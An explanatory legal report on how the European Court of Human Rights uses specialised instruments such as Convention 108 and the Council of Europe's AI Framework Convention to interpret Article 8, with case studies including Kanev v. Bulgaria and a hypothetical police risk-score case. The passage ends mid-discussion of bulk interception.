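# How human rights courts use new AI standards to interpret older rights, and whether this holds states to account

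## The courts, the rights and an AI treaty without a court

Human rights courts decide whether a state has respected the rights that a treaty guarantees to individuals. Most of those rights are short and broadly worded. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which dates from 1950, protects private and family life, home and correspondence. It does not mention wiretaps, databases or computers, but judges have applied it to all three. To decide what such a broad right requires in a particular case, they have often turned to newer, more detailed texts, such as a data protection treaty or a recommendation on police files. This report calls a right like Article 8 a *general right* and a text on one subject, binding or not, a *specialised instrument*. Using a specialised instrument to decide what a general right requires is *interpretive import*.

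The practice has a new use in artificial intelligence. The first international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, gives no court the power to hear complaints. Someone who believes that a state's AI system has violated her rights can still go to a human rights court and rely on an older right. *Indirect enforcement* occurs when the judges use AI standards to interpret that right, so that the state has to meet those standards even though the court cannot apply the AI treaty itself.

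### Two courts

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its court, the European Court of Human Rights, sits in Strasbourg and is usually called the Strasbourg Court. It has jurisdiction only over the European Convention on Human Rights and its protocols. Any person, group or non-governmental organisation that claims to be the victim of a violation by a member state may apply, whatever the applicant's nationality. Applicants must first try the remedies available in national courts, then apply within four months of the final national decision. States can also bring cases against each other, but they seldom do.

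A Strasbourg judgment binds the state that loses. The Court can find a violation and award compensation, but it cannot annul a statute or shut down a database. The state must end the violation and repair the consequences for the applicant. If the fault lies in legislation, the state must also change that legislation, under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, a body of government representatives.

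The Court of Justice of the European Union, or Luxembourg Court, interprets EU law for the EU's 27 member states. That law includes the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law. Individuals can challenge an EU measure in this court only in narrow circumstances, for instance when it concerns them directly and individually. Normally a person sues in a national court. The judge there refers the point of EU law on which the case depends to Luxembourg, then uses the answer to decide the case. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also sue a member state, and the Court can fine a state that fails to comply with a judgment.

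A Luxembourg ruling has a stronger effect inside a national legal system than a Strasbourg one, because a national judge must set aside a statute that conflicts with EU law without waiting for parliament to repeal it. The two bodies of case law are still connected. Where a Charter right corresponds to a right in the European Convention, the Charter gives it the same meaning and scope, though EU law may provide more protection.

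### How the Strasbourg Court applies Article 8

The Court works through Article 8 in a fixed order. Suppose, for example, that a police force photographs everyone at a demonstration, identifies them and keeps the records in a database with no deletion date. One of them is a teacher who broke no law.

The judges first ask whether there was an *interference* with the teacher's private life. There was, because the Court held in *Amann v. Switzerland* (2000) that a public authority interferes with a person's private life by storing information about it, whether or not anyone later uses that information. The teacher does not have to show that she lost a job because of the entry.

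The interference must next be *"in accordance with the law"*. The police need a basis in national law. Under a requirement lawyers call *quality of law*, people must also be able to find that law and foresee roughly when it will affect them, and it must contain safeguards against abuse. If the database rests on an internal police order that nobody outside the force has seen, the state loses at this point and the Court will normally go no further.

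If parliament then passes a statute on the database, the government has to name a *legitimate aim* from the list in Article 8, which includes national security, public safety and the prevention of disorder or crime. Governments almost always manage this, and here the prevention of disorder would qualify.

Finally, the interference must be *"necessary in a democratic society"*. This means that it must answer a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim, and that the reasons for it must be relevant and sufficient. States have some latitude in judging this, called the *margin of appreciation*, which depends on the right at stake and how far European states agree. The police may well have good reason to keep pictures of people who threw stones, at least for some years. They would struggle to defend applying the same rule to the teacher, particularly if she has no one to ask for deletion,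 so she would probably win.

However, Article 8 does not set the number of years after which storage becomes excessive, or specify which official should review a request for deletion. If the police add software that scores how likely each person in the database is to commit violence, the judges must also decide how accurate the score has to be, who should have tested it, and what the teacher is entitled to learn about it. They must find the answers elsewhere, and a treaty on AI is an obvious place to look.

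### What the Framework Convention requires

The Committee of Ministers adopted the AI treaty, known as the Framework Convention, on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its full title also mentions human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU and eleven non-European or observer states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations. Parties must apply the treaty to AI systems used by public authorities, and by private companies acting on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). For the rest of the private sector, each party can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence.

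Five of its articles matter most for a court that is looking for standards:

| Article | What each party must do |
|---|---|
| 8, transparency and oversight | Have "adequate" requirements in place, tailored to the context and the risk, including for identifying AI-generated content |
| 12, reliability | Take measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliable systems and trust in their outputs; these could include requirements on quality and security |
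| 14, remedies | Ensure accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations; have systems that can significantly affect rights documented; give affected people enough information to contest a decision |
| 15, procedural safeguards | Ensure effective procedural guarantees where a system significantly affects rights; seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know they are dealing with a machine |
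| 16, risk and impact management | Have risks identified, assessed, prevented and mitigated throughout a system's life, with monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use; assess the need for bans or moratoria |

Some of this is more concrete than anything in the text of the European Convention. If Article 14 bound the teacher's state, the state would have to ensure that she could get enough information about her risk score to contest a decision that the score had substantially informed. The treaty's Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024), which is a guide and not an authoritative interpretation, gives human review before or after a decision as one example of an effective guarantee under Article 15. It envisages that the reviewers have the competence, training and authority for the job.

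But the drafters left the parties wide discretion. Each party must provide remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations" and in a manner consistent with its domestic legal system. Each party also decides for itself which systems have a "significant" effect on human rights and which decisions a system has "substantially informed". A party's existing laws may be enough for it to comply. The Council of Europe's report also states that the provisions are intended to make existing human rights and obligations effective where AI is involved, and that none is intended to create new ones.

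Both governments and applicants can use that last point in arguments about indirect enforcement. A government can argue that a treaty which creates no new human rights obligations cannot add any to Article 8. An applicant can answer that the treaty spells out what Article 8 already required, and the drafting gives her some support. According to the Explanatory Report, "violations of human rights" in Article 14 of the treaty has the same meaning as in existing human rights treaties. The report cites, among others, Article 34 of the European Convention, which lets individuals apply to the Strasbourg court.

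### Why nobody can complain under it

Article 14 of the Framework Convention requires states to give the persons concerned an effective possibility "to lodge a complaint to competent authorities". These are national authorities, such as a data protection regulator or the body a state designates under Article 26 to oversee compliance. Article 26 requires them to be independent and impartial and to have the powers, expertise and resources for the work. National law determines what an individual can obtain from them.

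At the international level, only the parties take part in overseeing the treaty. Each must report on its implementation to the Conference of the Parties, which consists of the parties' representatives, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference has no fixed calendar. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes it when necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks for a meeting. It can discuss problems, hold public hearings and recommend how to interpret the treaty, but the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report confirms that its recommendations are not legally binding. If two parties disagree about what the treaty means, Article 29 directs them to negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice". The treaty does not set up a court or an expert committee to receive individual cases, nor does it give the Strasbourg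 Court jurisdiction.

The EU's membership gives the Luxembourg Court a possible role, because international agreements that the EU concludes become part of EU law. Once the treaty is in force, the court could interpret it in a case that arrived by the ordinary routes. Such a case would still not be a complaint under the treaty, and an individual could not easily rely on the treaty directly, since most of its duties require states to "adopt or maintain" measures of their own choosing.

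### Not yet in force

The treaty was not yet in force in December 2026, so it bound nobody. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states, and it then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. By 23 October 2026, the official Dutch register of treaties listed 21 signatories and one ratification (Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The Council of Europe (2026) had announced that ratification, by the EU, on 15 May. Albania, the most recent signatory, signed on 15 June, and the Council of Europe (2026) also put the total at 21. Even if the four remaining ratifications had all arrived on 24 October, the treaty could not have entered into force before February 2027.

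Some websites state that the treaty is in force. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, gave 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. In the register, the United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified, and France is not listed.

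France, like the other 26 EU member states, does not appear separately in the Treaty Database because the EU signed and ratified the treaty as a body. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. Unless an EU country joins in its own name, those three must come from the Council's other members. Fifteen of them have signed, including the United Kingdom, Ukraine and San Marino.

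### Convention 108, Convention 108+ and the AI Act

Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, opened for signature in 1981 and took effect in 1985. All 46 member states have ratified it, along with nine other countries. It requires anyone who processes personal data by automated means to do so fairly and lawfully, for specified purposes, with accurate data and for no longer than those purposes require. It also gives people a right to see and correct the data others hold about them. Like the AI treaty, it has no court of its own, so the Strasbourg Court's long use of it is the closest precedent for how courts might use the AI treaty.

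Convention 108+, the modernised version of Convention 108 that the Council of Europe adopted in 2018 as an amending protocol, applies more directly to AI. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing, unless their views are taken into account. They also gain a right to learn the reasoning behind data processing whose results are applied to them. The protocol needs 38 ratifications to take effect, and was still a few short in early 2025.

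The AI Act, an EU regulation of June 2024, applies directly in the member states. The European Commission described it as the first comprehensive regulation of AI in a memorandum reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025). The Act bans a short list of practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, border control and access to public benefits. Regulators enforce it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission had questioned the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. When the EU ratified the Framework Convention, it declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through the Act. The Luxembourg Court can interpret and apply the Act as ordinary EU law, while the Strasbourg Court can treat it only as a specialised instrument.

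### The case for going through another court

Indirect enforcement is attractive because each system has what the other lacks. The detailed AI standards are in a treaty that is not yet in force and will give individuals no international forum when it is. Individuals in 46 states can bring cases to the Strasbourg Court, and its judgments are binding, but the right it applies contains no detail on AI. Using the standards to interpret that right would join the two systems without governments having to negotiate and ratify another treaty.

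There are four competing views on whether courts should use AI standards to interpret older rights, and whether it would work. The most favourable is that courts can read AI standards into existing rights, as they have already done with standards on telephone tapping and police files. Critics of the surveillance judgments reply that safeguards legitimise mass surveillance, because courts that examine how a power is authorised and supervised end up approving powers they might have refused. A third view is that judges should not import standards that states have not accepted, and this objection is clearly strong while the AI treaty has only one ratification. The fourth is that AI needs regulators, because judgments come years after the harm and deal with one case at a time.

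## How a court reads a specialised instrument into a general right

A court that uses a data protection treaty to interpret Article 8 needs a legal basis for looking outside the European Convention. The Strasbourg Court has two. The first is a general rule of international law on how to interpret treaties, which on its ordinary wording covers only law that binds the states concerned. The second is a much broader doctrine that the Court's judges developed themselves.

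### The Vienna rule and the living instrument

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out how to interpret treaties. Under Article 31, the interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Article 31(3)(c) also requires the interpreter to take account of "any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties". Polgári's *The Role of the Vienna Rules in the Interpretation of the ECHR* traces the Strasbourg Court's use of Article 31 to *Golder v. the United Kingdom* (1975), decided five years before the Vienna Convention took effect.

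Convention 108 easily passes this test because it is relevant to a dispute about police records and binds every member state. A recommendation of the Committee of Ministers fails because it is not binding. The Framework Convention also fails until it enters into force.

The European Court of Human Rights' own doctrine comes from *Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* (1978). A juvenile court on the Isle of Man had sentenced a 15-year-old boy to three strokes of the birch for assault. The island's Attorney-General defended the punishment by citing local opinion, including a petition signed by about 31,000 of the island's 45,000 voters. The Court replied that the Convention is "a living instrument" that judges must interpret in the light of "present-day conditions". Those conditions included the penal standards commonly accepted by member states, the great majority of which did not birch offenders.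 The Court held that the punishment was degrading and violated Article 3.

In that reasoning, the court relied on what other states did, not any treaty about corporal punishment. The living instrument doctrine therefore allows the meaning of a right to change without an amendment, and judges can look beyond binding texts for evidence of the change.

Linos-Alexander Sicilianos, a former President of the Court, listed three limits on this kind of interpretation in a seminar paper in *Interpretation of the European Convention on Human Rights*. The new reading must not contradict the text, which is why the Court refused in 1986 to find a right to divorce in the right to marry. It must fit the treaty's object and purpose. It must also reflect present conditions, not those the judges expect in the future. This last limit matters most for AI, where many of the standards are only a few years old.

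### Demir and Baykara: instruments a state has not ratified

Turkey challenged the whole practice in *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008). The case concerned Tüm Bel Sen, a union of municipal civil servants that had signed a collective agreement with the city of Gaziantep. In 1995 Turkey's Court of Cassation ruled that the union had never acquired legal personality. The ruling cancelled the agreement retroactively, and union members had to pay back the extra wages they had received.

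The applicants relied on Article 11 of the European Convention, which protects the right to form and join trade unions but does not mention collective bargaining. The European Social Charter, a Council of Europe treaty on social and economic rights, does mention it, but Turkey had ratified the Charter in 1989 without accepting Article 5, on the right to organise, or Article 6, on the right to bargain collectively. The Turkish government argued that Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties let the Court consider only instruments that bound Turkey. Using the Charter, it said, would indirectly impose the two articles Turkey had not accepted.

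The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, the panel of 17 judges that hears the most important cases, rejected this. It observed that the Court had never distinguished between texts that the respondent state had signed or ratified and texts that it had not. It cited *Marckx v. Belgium* (1979), on children born outside marriage, where the Court had relied on two conventions that Belgium had not ratified. In a Turkish case about pollution, the Court had built on the Aarhus Convention, a United Nations treaty on environmental information that Turkey had not signed. In three cases on the immunity of foreign states, it had taken note of a European convention that eight states had ratified.

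The Court required the outside instruments to show a continuous evolution, either in international law or in the domestic law of most member states, and to show, "in a precise area, that there is common ground in modern societies". It set no minimum number of ratifications. In *Marckx*, few states had ratified the treaties, but the domestic law of the great majority of member states was moving in the same direction, so the Court did not have to rely on the treaties alone.

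The phrase "in a precise area" is a stricter requirement than it looks. A dozen declarations that AI should respect human dignity would show common ground among European states on dignity, but not on what the police must tell a person about her risk score.

Turkey also pointed out that member states had declined to support a new protocol adding economic and social rights to the European Convention. But the same states had wanted to strengthen the Social Charter, and the judges counted this as evidence of a consensus in favour of such rights. The Court then held that Article 11 includes a right to bargain collectively.

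*Demir and Baykara* remains the usual authority for using outside instruments to interpret Convention rights. Staes (2018), in *When the European Court of Human Rights refers to External Instruments*, criticised the Grand Chamber for being inconsistent about whether judges must consult such instruments or merely may, and for not addressing the particular difficulty of non-binding texts. The criticism is fair. In the judgment's conclusion, the Court wrote that it "can and must" take international law into account, and in the next sentence that a consensus "may" be relevant.

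### Four things an instrument can do in a judgment

Staes read all 136 judgments that the Grand Chamber gave between *Demir and Baykara* and the end of 2015, and found references to outside instruments in the legal reasoning of about 70 per cent of them. Some of these references decide the case and others have little bearing on it, so whether a court held a state to a standard depends on how the judges used that standard.

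An instrument can *fix the meaning of a word*. In 1981 a woman telephoned a Swiss businessman named Amann from the Soviet embassy in Bern to order a hair-removal device. The authorities intercepted the call and made out a card on him for their national security index. In *Amann v. Switzerland* (2000) the Grand Chamber held that this fell within his "private life", although the call was about a sale. It noted that this broad reading matched Convention 108, which defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable individual. The judges relied on the same definition later that year in *Rotaru v. Romania*, although Romania had signed Convention 108 but not yet ratified it. The Romanian intelligence service held a file on a man's student politics from some fifty years before, part of which actually concerned someone else with the same name. The judges added that even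 public information can fall within private life once the authorities systematically collect and store it.

In both cases the Court already had its own arguments for reading Article 8 to cover the card and the file, and the treaty supported that reading. The Court did not yet use the treaty to specify how either government should run an index.

Convention 108 played a larger part in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, decided three weeks after *Demir and Baykara*. S. was eleven when the police took his fingerprints and DNA on suspicion of attempted robbery. A court acquitted him, and prosecutors dropped a harassment case against Michael Marper, but the police kept both applicants' fingerprints and DNA and could do so indefinitely. The Grand Chamber used Convention 108 as a source of specific safeguards. It held that domestic law should ensure that stored data are relevant and not excessive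 for their purpose, that the authorities keep them in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires, and that there are adequate guarantees against misuse. These conditions come almost directly from Articles 5 and 7 of the Convention. The Court also cited a non-binding 1987 Committee of Ministers recommendation on police data. The conditions were specific enough to test a state's conduct against, and the United Kingdom did not meet them.

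*S. and Marper* also shows how judges use outside material to *establish a European consensus*. England, Wales and Northern Ireland were the only jurisdictions in the Council of Europe that allowed the indefinite storage of fingerprints and DNA from anyone of any age suspected of any recordable offence. The more states agree, the narrower the margin of appreciation for a state that differs. The Court's research staff compare national laws to see how far states agree, and Sicilianos reports that national supreme courts now contribute to these surveys. Wide agreement does not always lead the Court to require what most states do. In *Mugemangango v. Belgium* (2020), a case about a disputed election, 32 of the 38 states surveyed let people take such disputes to a judge, but the Court required only a fair and reasoned decision, not a judicial remedy.

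Finally, there is *mere citation*. Before its analysis, the Court sets out national and international texts under the heading "relevant legal framework", and some of them never affect the result. Staes found that the Court sometimes cites an instrument and then ignores or contradicts it, typically when the instrument would give people more protection than the judges are ready to grant. She also found that the most controversial practice, openly expanding a right on the basis of non-binding texts, was extremely rare.

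### Kanev: the facts and the gap

The European Court of Human Rights used several of these techniques in its judgment in *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria*, which a Chamber of seven judges delivered on 28 April 2026.

In mid-2021 Bulgaria's caretaker interior minister said publicly that several authorities, including the State Agency for National Security, had been intercepting the communications of politicians and activists "nearly round the clock" during a long series of anti-government protests. Krasimir Kanev, chair of the human rights association Bulgarian Helsinki Committee, asked the Agency whether its databases contained information on the use of intelligence methods against him or the association, and whether it had recruited informers among the association's members or staff in the past ten years.

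The Agency refused to say, arguing that any response to a query about its databases was classified, even a plain "no". Kanev sued and lost at two levels of court, and neither court looked at whatever the Agency held. The Supreme Administrative Court reasoned that he could not obtain the information as evidence because the case was about whether the Agency had to disclose it.

In Strasbourg the government argued that there had been no interference with anyone's private life, because nothing showed that the Agency had collected data on the applicants. The judges answered that the refusal to confirm or deny was itself an interference. Otherwise a security service could escape review by keeping quiet.

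They then asked whether the interference was "in accordance with the law". The refusal was based on a 2007 Bulgarian statute, so the dispute was about the quality of the law, particularly its safeguards. The Court agreed with the government on one point, that a security service may have good reason to withhold a person's file, or even whether a file exists, and that Article 8 does not by itself forbid this. But if the person affected cannot check what the service is doing, someone else has to, and Article 8 does not specify who that should be or what powers they need.

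### Where the judges looked

In paragraph 240 of the judgment, the Court identifies two sources for the answer: data protection law, as developed by the EU, the Council of Europe and individual states, and its own case law on situations that raise the same problem, above all the bulk interception of communications. The paragraph refers back to particular passages, so readers can see what the judges took from each text.

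| Material | What it contributed | Its status for Bulgaria |
|---|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's 2016 law on police data | A supervisory authority that checks data on a person's behalf, can see all of it and can order its correction or deletion | Binding, but not for national security |
| Explanatory report to the 2001 protocol to Convention 108 | An authority that acts as intermediary between the person and the body holding the data | Bulgaria had ratified the protocol; the report only explains it |
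| Explanatory report to Convention 108+ | Independent and effective review, even where a state limits its regulator's powers for national security | Bulgaria had ratified; the treaty was not in force |
| Laws of other European states | Working arrangements for supervising intelligence data | None |
| Bulk interception judgments | A complaints body for people who cannot find out whether the state has intercepted their communications | Existing interpretations of Article 8 |

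The Luxembourg Court had held in 2024 that the Directive does not apply to data processing for national security. The Strasbourg judges cited that ruling but still consulted the Directive, without applying it, to see how lawmakers had handled a person who cannot see her own data. Under the Directive, the supervisory authority examines the file for her and tells her, at a minimum, that it has made all the necessary checks.

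The Court also looked to national laws for a list of safeguards. According to figures it took from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, data protection authorities in 2023 had full powers over the intelligence services in only five EU states, limited powers in seven and none in fifteen. These figures would have been very weak evidence of a consensus that such authorities should supervise intelligence services, but even a few working examples are useful for compiling a list of safeguards.

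The judgment also contains mere citation. It summarises the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, over many paragraphs, but paragraph 240 refers to none of them.

### Five requirements, and how Bulgaria's bodies measured up

In paragraph 242 the Court drew a general rule from this material. Where a public authority may legitimately keep people in the dark about how it processes data, an independent authority must be able to scrutinise that processing for them. That authority must:

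1. be sufficiently independent;
2. follow a fair procedure, with argument from both sides as far as secrecy allows;
3. be able to obtain and examine all the relevant material;
4. be able to consider properly whether the processing complies with the European Convention;
5. be able to give reasoned decisions that bind the body holding the data.

The arrangement must also work in practice. A state may combine several mechanisms, so a weakness in one can be made good by another.

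The judges then examined everything Bulgaria had put forward, starting with the administrative courts. These courts were independent and could give binding rulings, but they had never seen the material. They had also accepted the Agency's view that disclosure would be harmful, without knowing its reasons or whether it had considered Kanev's case individually. A judge reviewing a refusal on those terms can check little more than whether the Agency cited the right section of the statute.

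Bulgaria's data protection authority, the Commission for the Protection of Personal Data, had strong formal powers. One statute gave it supervision over the Agency's handling of personal data. Another, amended in 2019, excluded national security from the data protection rules unless a law expressly provided otherwise. It was unclear how the two statutes interacted. The Court found no sign that the authority had ever inspected the Agency's operational data, except perhaps during an audit in 2009. In the one known case that raised the question, the authority had considered such operations outside its remit.

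The National Bureau, which oversees covert surveillance, could examine only certain methods, and the Court noted that defects it had identified in 2022 apparently remained. The Bureau seems to have investigated Kanev's complaint only by writing to the services and reading their replies. The Agency's reply was classified, and the Bureau told Kanev that it had found no indication of unlawful surveillance.

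There was also a parliamentary committee, which could take up individual cases but could not order anything, and there was no evidence that it checked the Agency's data processing regularly or in detail. Supervision by the government and the President did not count as independent, and general political oversight could not be expected to prevent abuses against individuals. No body met all five requirements, and the bodies did not make up for one another's weaknesses. The applicants had therefore lacked the minimum protection against arbitrary processing, and the interference was not in accordance with the law. The Court did not consider whether the interference was necessary.

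The vote was five to two, according to the Sofia Globe's *European court*. The two dissenting judges would have declared the case inadmissible and saw no need to bring EU data protection law into the supervision of intelligence services.

### What the import added

The judgment itself gives the dissenters some support on that last point. Nearly all of the five requirements were already in the bulk interception cases, and the Court said that the solutions from its two sources "largely overlap", so Bulgaria would probably have lost even without the Directive.

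The data protection material seems to have influenced the rule's scope. The earlier requirements were about intercepted communications, but Kanev had asked about intelligence-gathering in general, which could include informers or agents following someone. Data protection law applies to information however the authorities obtained it, and the rule in paragraph 242 is just as broad. It refers to data processing by "a public authority", and to secrecy that protects the purpose of the processing "or another valid interest". The rule could therefore cover a tax office that conceals how its software selects people for inspection.

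The applicants gained little from the judgment. The Court considered the finding of a violation sufficient and awarded no compensation, but it ordered Bulgaria to pay the association €205.56 in costs. Kanev did not learn whether the Agency had a file on him. Bulgaria must change its system but can choose how to meet the five requirements.

### A bolder reading in Colombia

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which applies the American Convention on Human Rights, faced a similar problem in a case it decided in October 2023. Colombian intelligence services had spied for years on the José Alvear Restrepo Lawyers' Collective, which represents victims of human rights abuses. The American Convention protects privacy in Article 11 and freedom of expression, including access to information, in Article 13. Like the European Convention, it does not mention personal data.

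This court has firmer authority for using outside texts, because Article 29 of the American Convention forbids any interpretation that would restrict a right recognised in national law or in another treaty to which the state is a party. The judges derived a separate right to "informational self-determination" from the text of the Convention, regional data protection principles, the laws of Latin American states and Strasbourg's surveillance judgments. This right allows people to find out what data public bodies hold about them and to have errors corrected. It extends to intelligence archives, though the state may restrict access where this is necessary and proportionate. The judges also required a court's authorisation before the most intrusive surveillance, such as the interception of communications.

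Under *Kanev*, a security service in the Strasbourg system may stay silent as long as an independent body can examine the file. In the Inter-American system, a person starts with a right to see the file, and the state must justify keeping it from her. The two courts worked with much the same kind of material, so the material cannot explain the difference. Judges who draw on an imported instrument still decide how far to extend the right.

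### A hypothetical case under Article 14 of the Framework Convention

The following case is invented. The teacher whom the police photographed at a demonstration now also has a risk score. Software rates her as likely to commit violence, and officers have twice turned her away from a protest. She asks what the score is based on, but the police refuse to tell her because people who knew could learn to avoid a high rating. The national courts uphold the refusal without examining the system, and she applies to Strasbourg under Article 8.

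The judges would easily find an interference and would soon consider safeguards. They could then turn to Article 14, which sets out duties to document AI systems and to inform the people affected.

Her legal route depends on whether her state has ratified the treaty. If it has, and the treaty is in force, the government cannot complain, as Turkey did, that the judges are using a text it never accepted. If it has not, she has to show common ground in a precise area. She could cite Convention 108+, which gives people a right to learn the reasoning behind data processing, along with the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems and any national laws that entitle people to an explanation of automated decisions. It is hard to say whether that would be enough, since the Belgian election case suggests that the Court can remain cautious even when most states agree.

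If the judges accept the teacher's argument and use Article 14 to supply safeguards, the police would need records of how the system works, and she would need enough information to dispute her score. This might mean giving her a list of the factors the system considers, which the treaty's Explanatory Report describes as one form of transparency. *Kanev* shows that the Court is willing to draw on explanatory reports. If the police have a valid reason to keep the factors secret, the rule in paragraph 242 would apply instead, and an independent body would have to examine the system for her. A regulator that can see her score but not the system's documentation would fail the third requirement.

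The government would have two good replies. It could say that an officer took each decision and that the score was only one thing he considered, so the system had not "substantially informed" the result. The treaty leaves each party to apply that test. The government could also argue that judges should not restore a right that governments removed during drafting. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that the treaty's principles can help to develop human rights law, but she also records that early drafts gave people affected by AI a right of access to the relevant records, which the negotiators had removed by July 2023.

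The teacher could answer the first reply by saying that officers had nothing else against her, if the police files bear this out. Her answer to the second is that she needs only enough information to contest the decision, which the negotiators kept in the text, and not all the records, which they deleted from it. If she won, the Court would find a violation of Article 8 alone, but her state would still have to start documenting the system and provide a way to challenge its scores.

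## The view that existing rights can carry AI standards

The teacher can win her case only if judges are willing to use AI standards as they have used data protection law. Some people close to the Strasbourg Court expect that they will. They think Article 8 and the other general rights need no amendment to cover AI, because judges can work out the details case by case using newer instruments. Supporters can point to the detailed rules on secret surveillance that the Court has already developed from Article 8.

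### What a judge and a handbook propose

Arnfinn Bårdsen, a judge at the Strasbourg Court, described the method in Verfassungsblog's *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights* (2025). He ruled out any "grand Master Plan" and wrote that the judges would have to understand the technology, build on existing case law on subjects such as online safety, data transfers and journalists' sources, and apply the living instrument doctrine. He expected the Court to consider any emerging consensus in national, EU and international law when deciding how far to go. This is interpretive import, although Bårdsen did not commit the Court to using any particular AI instrument.

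He also argued that the Court has little choice, because without the living instrument doctrine the European Convention would already be "completely outdated" and have no real bearing on AI. This is a strong argument. Article 8 covers DNA profiles only because judges extended it to them, and anyone who accepts that extension but would not extend the article to risk scores has to explain the difference.

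The Council of Europe makes a broader case in its *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for government officials. It argues that the European Convention sets basic standards for AI even in states that have not joined the Framework Convention, and in areas that the treaty does not cover. The argument therefore applies to every member state until the treaty takes effect, and to national security even afterwards.

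In its online chapter on general principles, *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, the Council of Europe says that *positive obligations*, a state's duties to act to protect a right as well as refrain from violating it, may require the state to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems. It then cites the Framework Convention's rule on risk assessment, using the newer treaty to indicate the likely content of a duty that comes from the older one. The chapter also recalls the warning in *S. and Marper* that a state claiming a "pioneer role" in new technology bears special responsibility for striking the right balance, so a government that claims to lead Europe in police AI should expect closer scrutiny.

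Neither text binds the Court, and the handbook states that it does not predict how the Court will decide future cases. The Court's President, Mattias Guyomar, was even less specific in his speech of 20 November 2026. According to the Court's summary, *President delivers closing remarks at conference on digital justice and fundamental rights* (2026), he said the Convention must be faithful to its foundations and attentive to a changing world. That description is consistent with Bårdsen's view, but also with the view that judges should leave AI to parliaments.

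### Klass and Zakharov: complaining about a secret

People seldom know that they are under secret surveillance, or that a computer has scored them or matched them against a watch list. If the Court required people to prove that this had happened to them, the most secretive governments would be the hardest to sue.

In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a 1968 law that allowed the authorities to open letters and tap telephones, in some cases without ever telling the person concerned. The government told the European Court of Human Rights that it had never used these powers against them. The Court still let them bring the complaint, holding that a law permitting secret surveillance can, by its mere existence, interfere with the rights of everyone the authorities could use it against.

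The lawyers then lost because the judges accepted that espionage and terrorism could justify secret surveillance and were satisfied with Germany's safeguards. Those safeguards relied on a parliamentary board and an independent commission instead of a court.

Later judgments did not apply *Klass* consistently, and some expected applicants to show a reasonable likelihood that someone had watched them. The Grand Chamber settled the matter in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Zakharov, the editor-in-chief of a publishing company, complained that mobile phone operators had installed equipment giving the security service direct access to their customers' calls. He could not prove that anyone had listened to his. The Court adopted a test with two parts:

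- **The scope of the law.** The law must be capable of affecting the applicant, either because he belongs to a group that it targets or because it allows the authorities to intercept the communications of anyone who uses the service.
- **The remedies available at home.** If someone who suspects surveillance has no effective remedy, the law's existence is itself an interference, and he need not show that he is at any particular risk. If there is an effective remedy, he must show that his personal situation puts him at risk.

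Zakharov met the test because the system covered every mobile phone user and Russian remedies were ineffective. He also won on the merits. Russian law required a judge's permission for interception, but the security service did not have to show that permission to the phone operator and was technically able to listen without it.

The test gives states a reason to create effective remedies, because these make it harder to bring a speculative case in Strasbourg. It would also suit many AI systems. Suppose a tax office secretly scores every taxpayer for risk of fraud. Any taxpayer would meet the first condition, and if no independent body could check her score, she could complain without proving that she had been scored. But she would first have to persuade the judges to extend a test designed for secret surveillance to secret scoring. *Kanev* would help her, because in that case a refusal to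 confirm or deny was itself an interference.

### Six safeguards, then bulk interception

Over the years, the Court also compiled a list of what a law on interception must contain. The usual reference is *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006), brought by a German journalist living in Uruguay and a man who took messages for her. They objected to "strategic monitoring", in which German intelligence searched international communications for particular words. The Court dismissed their application as manifestly ill-founded, but its decision set out six minimum safeguards. The law must specify:

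1. the offences that can justify interception;
2. the categories of people whose communications the authorities may intercept;
3. a time limit;
4. the procedure for examining, using and storing the data;
5. the precautions for passing data to others;
6. when the authorities must erase the recordings.

The Council of Europe's *Privacy and data protection; Freedom of Expression and Freedom of Assembly*, the handbook's chapter on policing, repeats these safeguards in its guidance on AI surveillance.

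The list did not fit bulk interception, in which an intelligence service collects large volumes of communications and then searches them with *selectors* such as names, phone numbers or email addresses. A service looking for unknown threats abroad may have no offence or suspect in mind, so the first two safeguards make little sense. At least seven European states officially used bulk interception by 2021, according to a survey in the Court's *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* judgment.

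The Grand Chamber revised the list in two judgments on 25 May 2021. Campaign groups and journalists brought the first case, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, after Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American and British surveillance. Centrum för rättvisa, a Swedish human rights foundation, brought the second.

The judges divided bulk interception into four stages:

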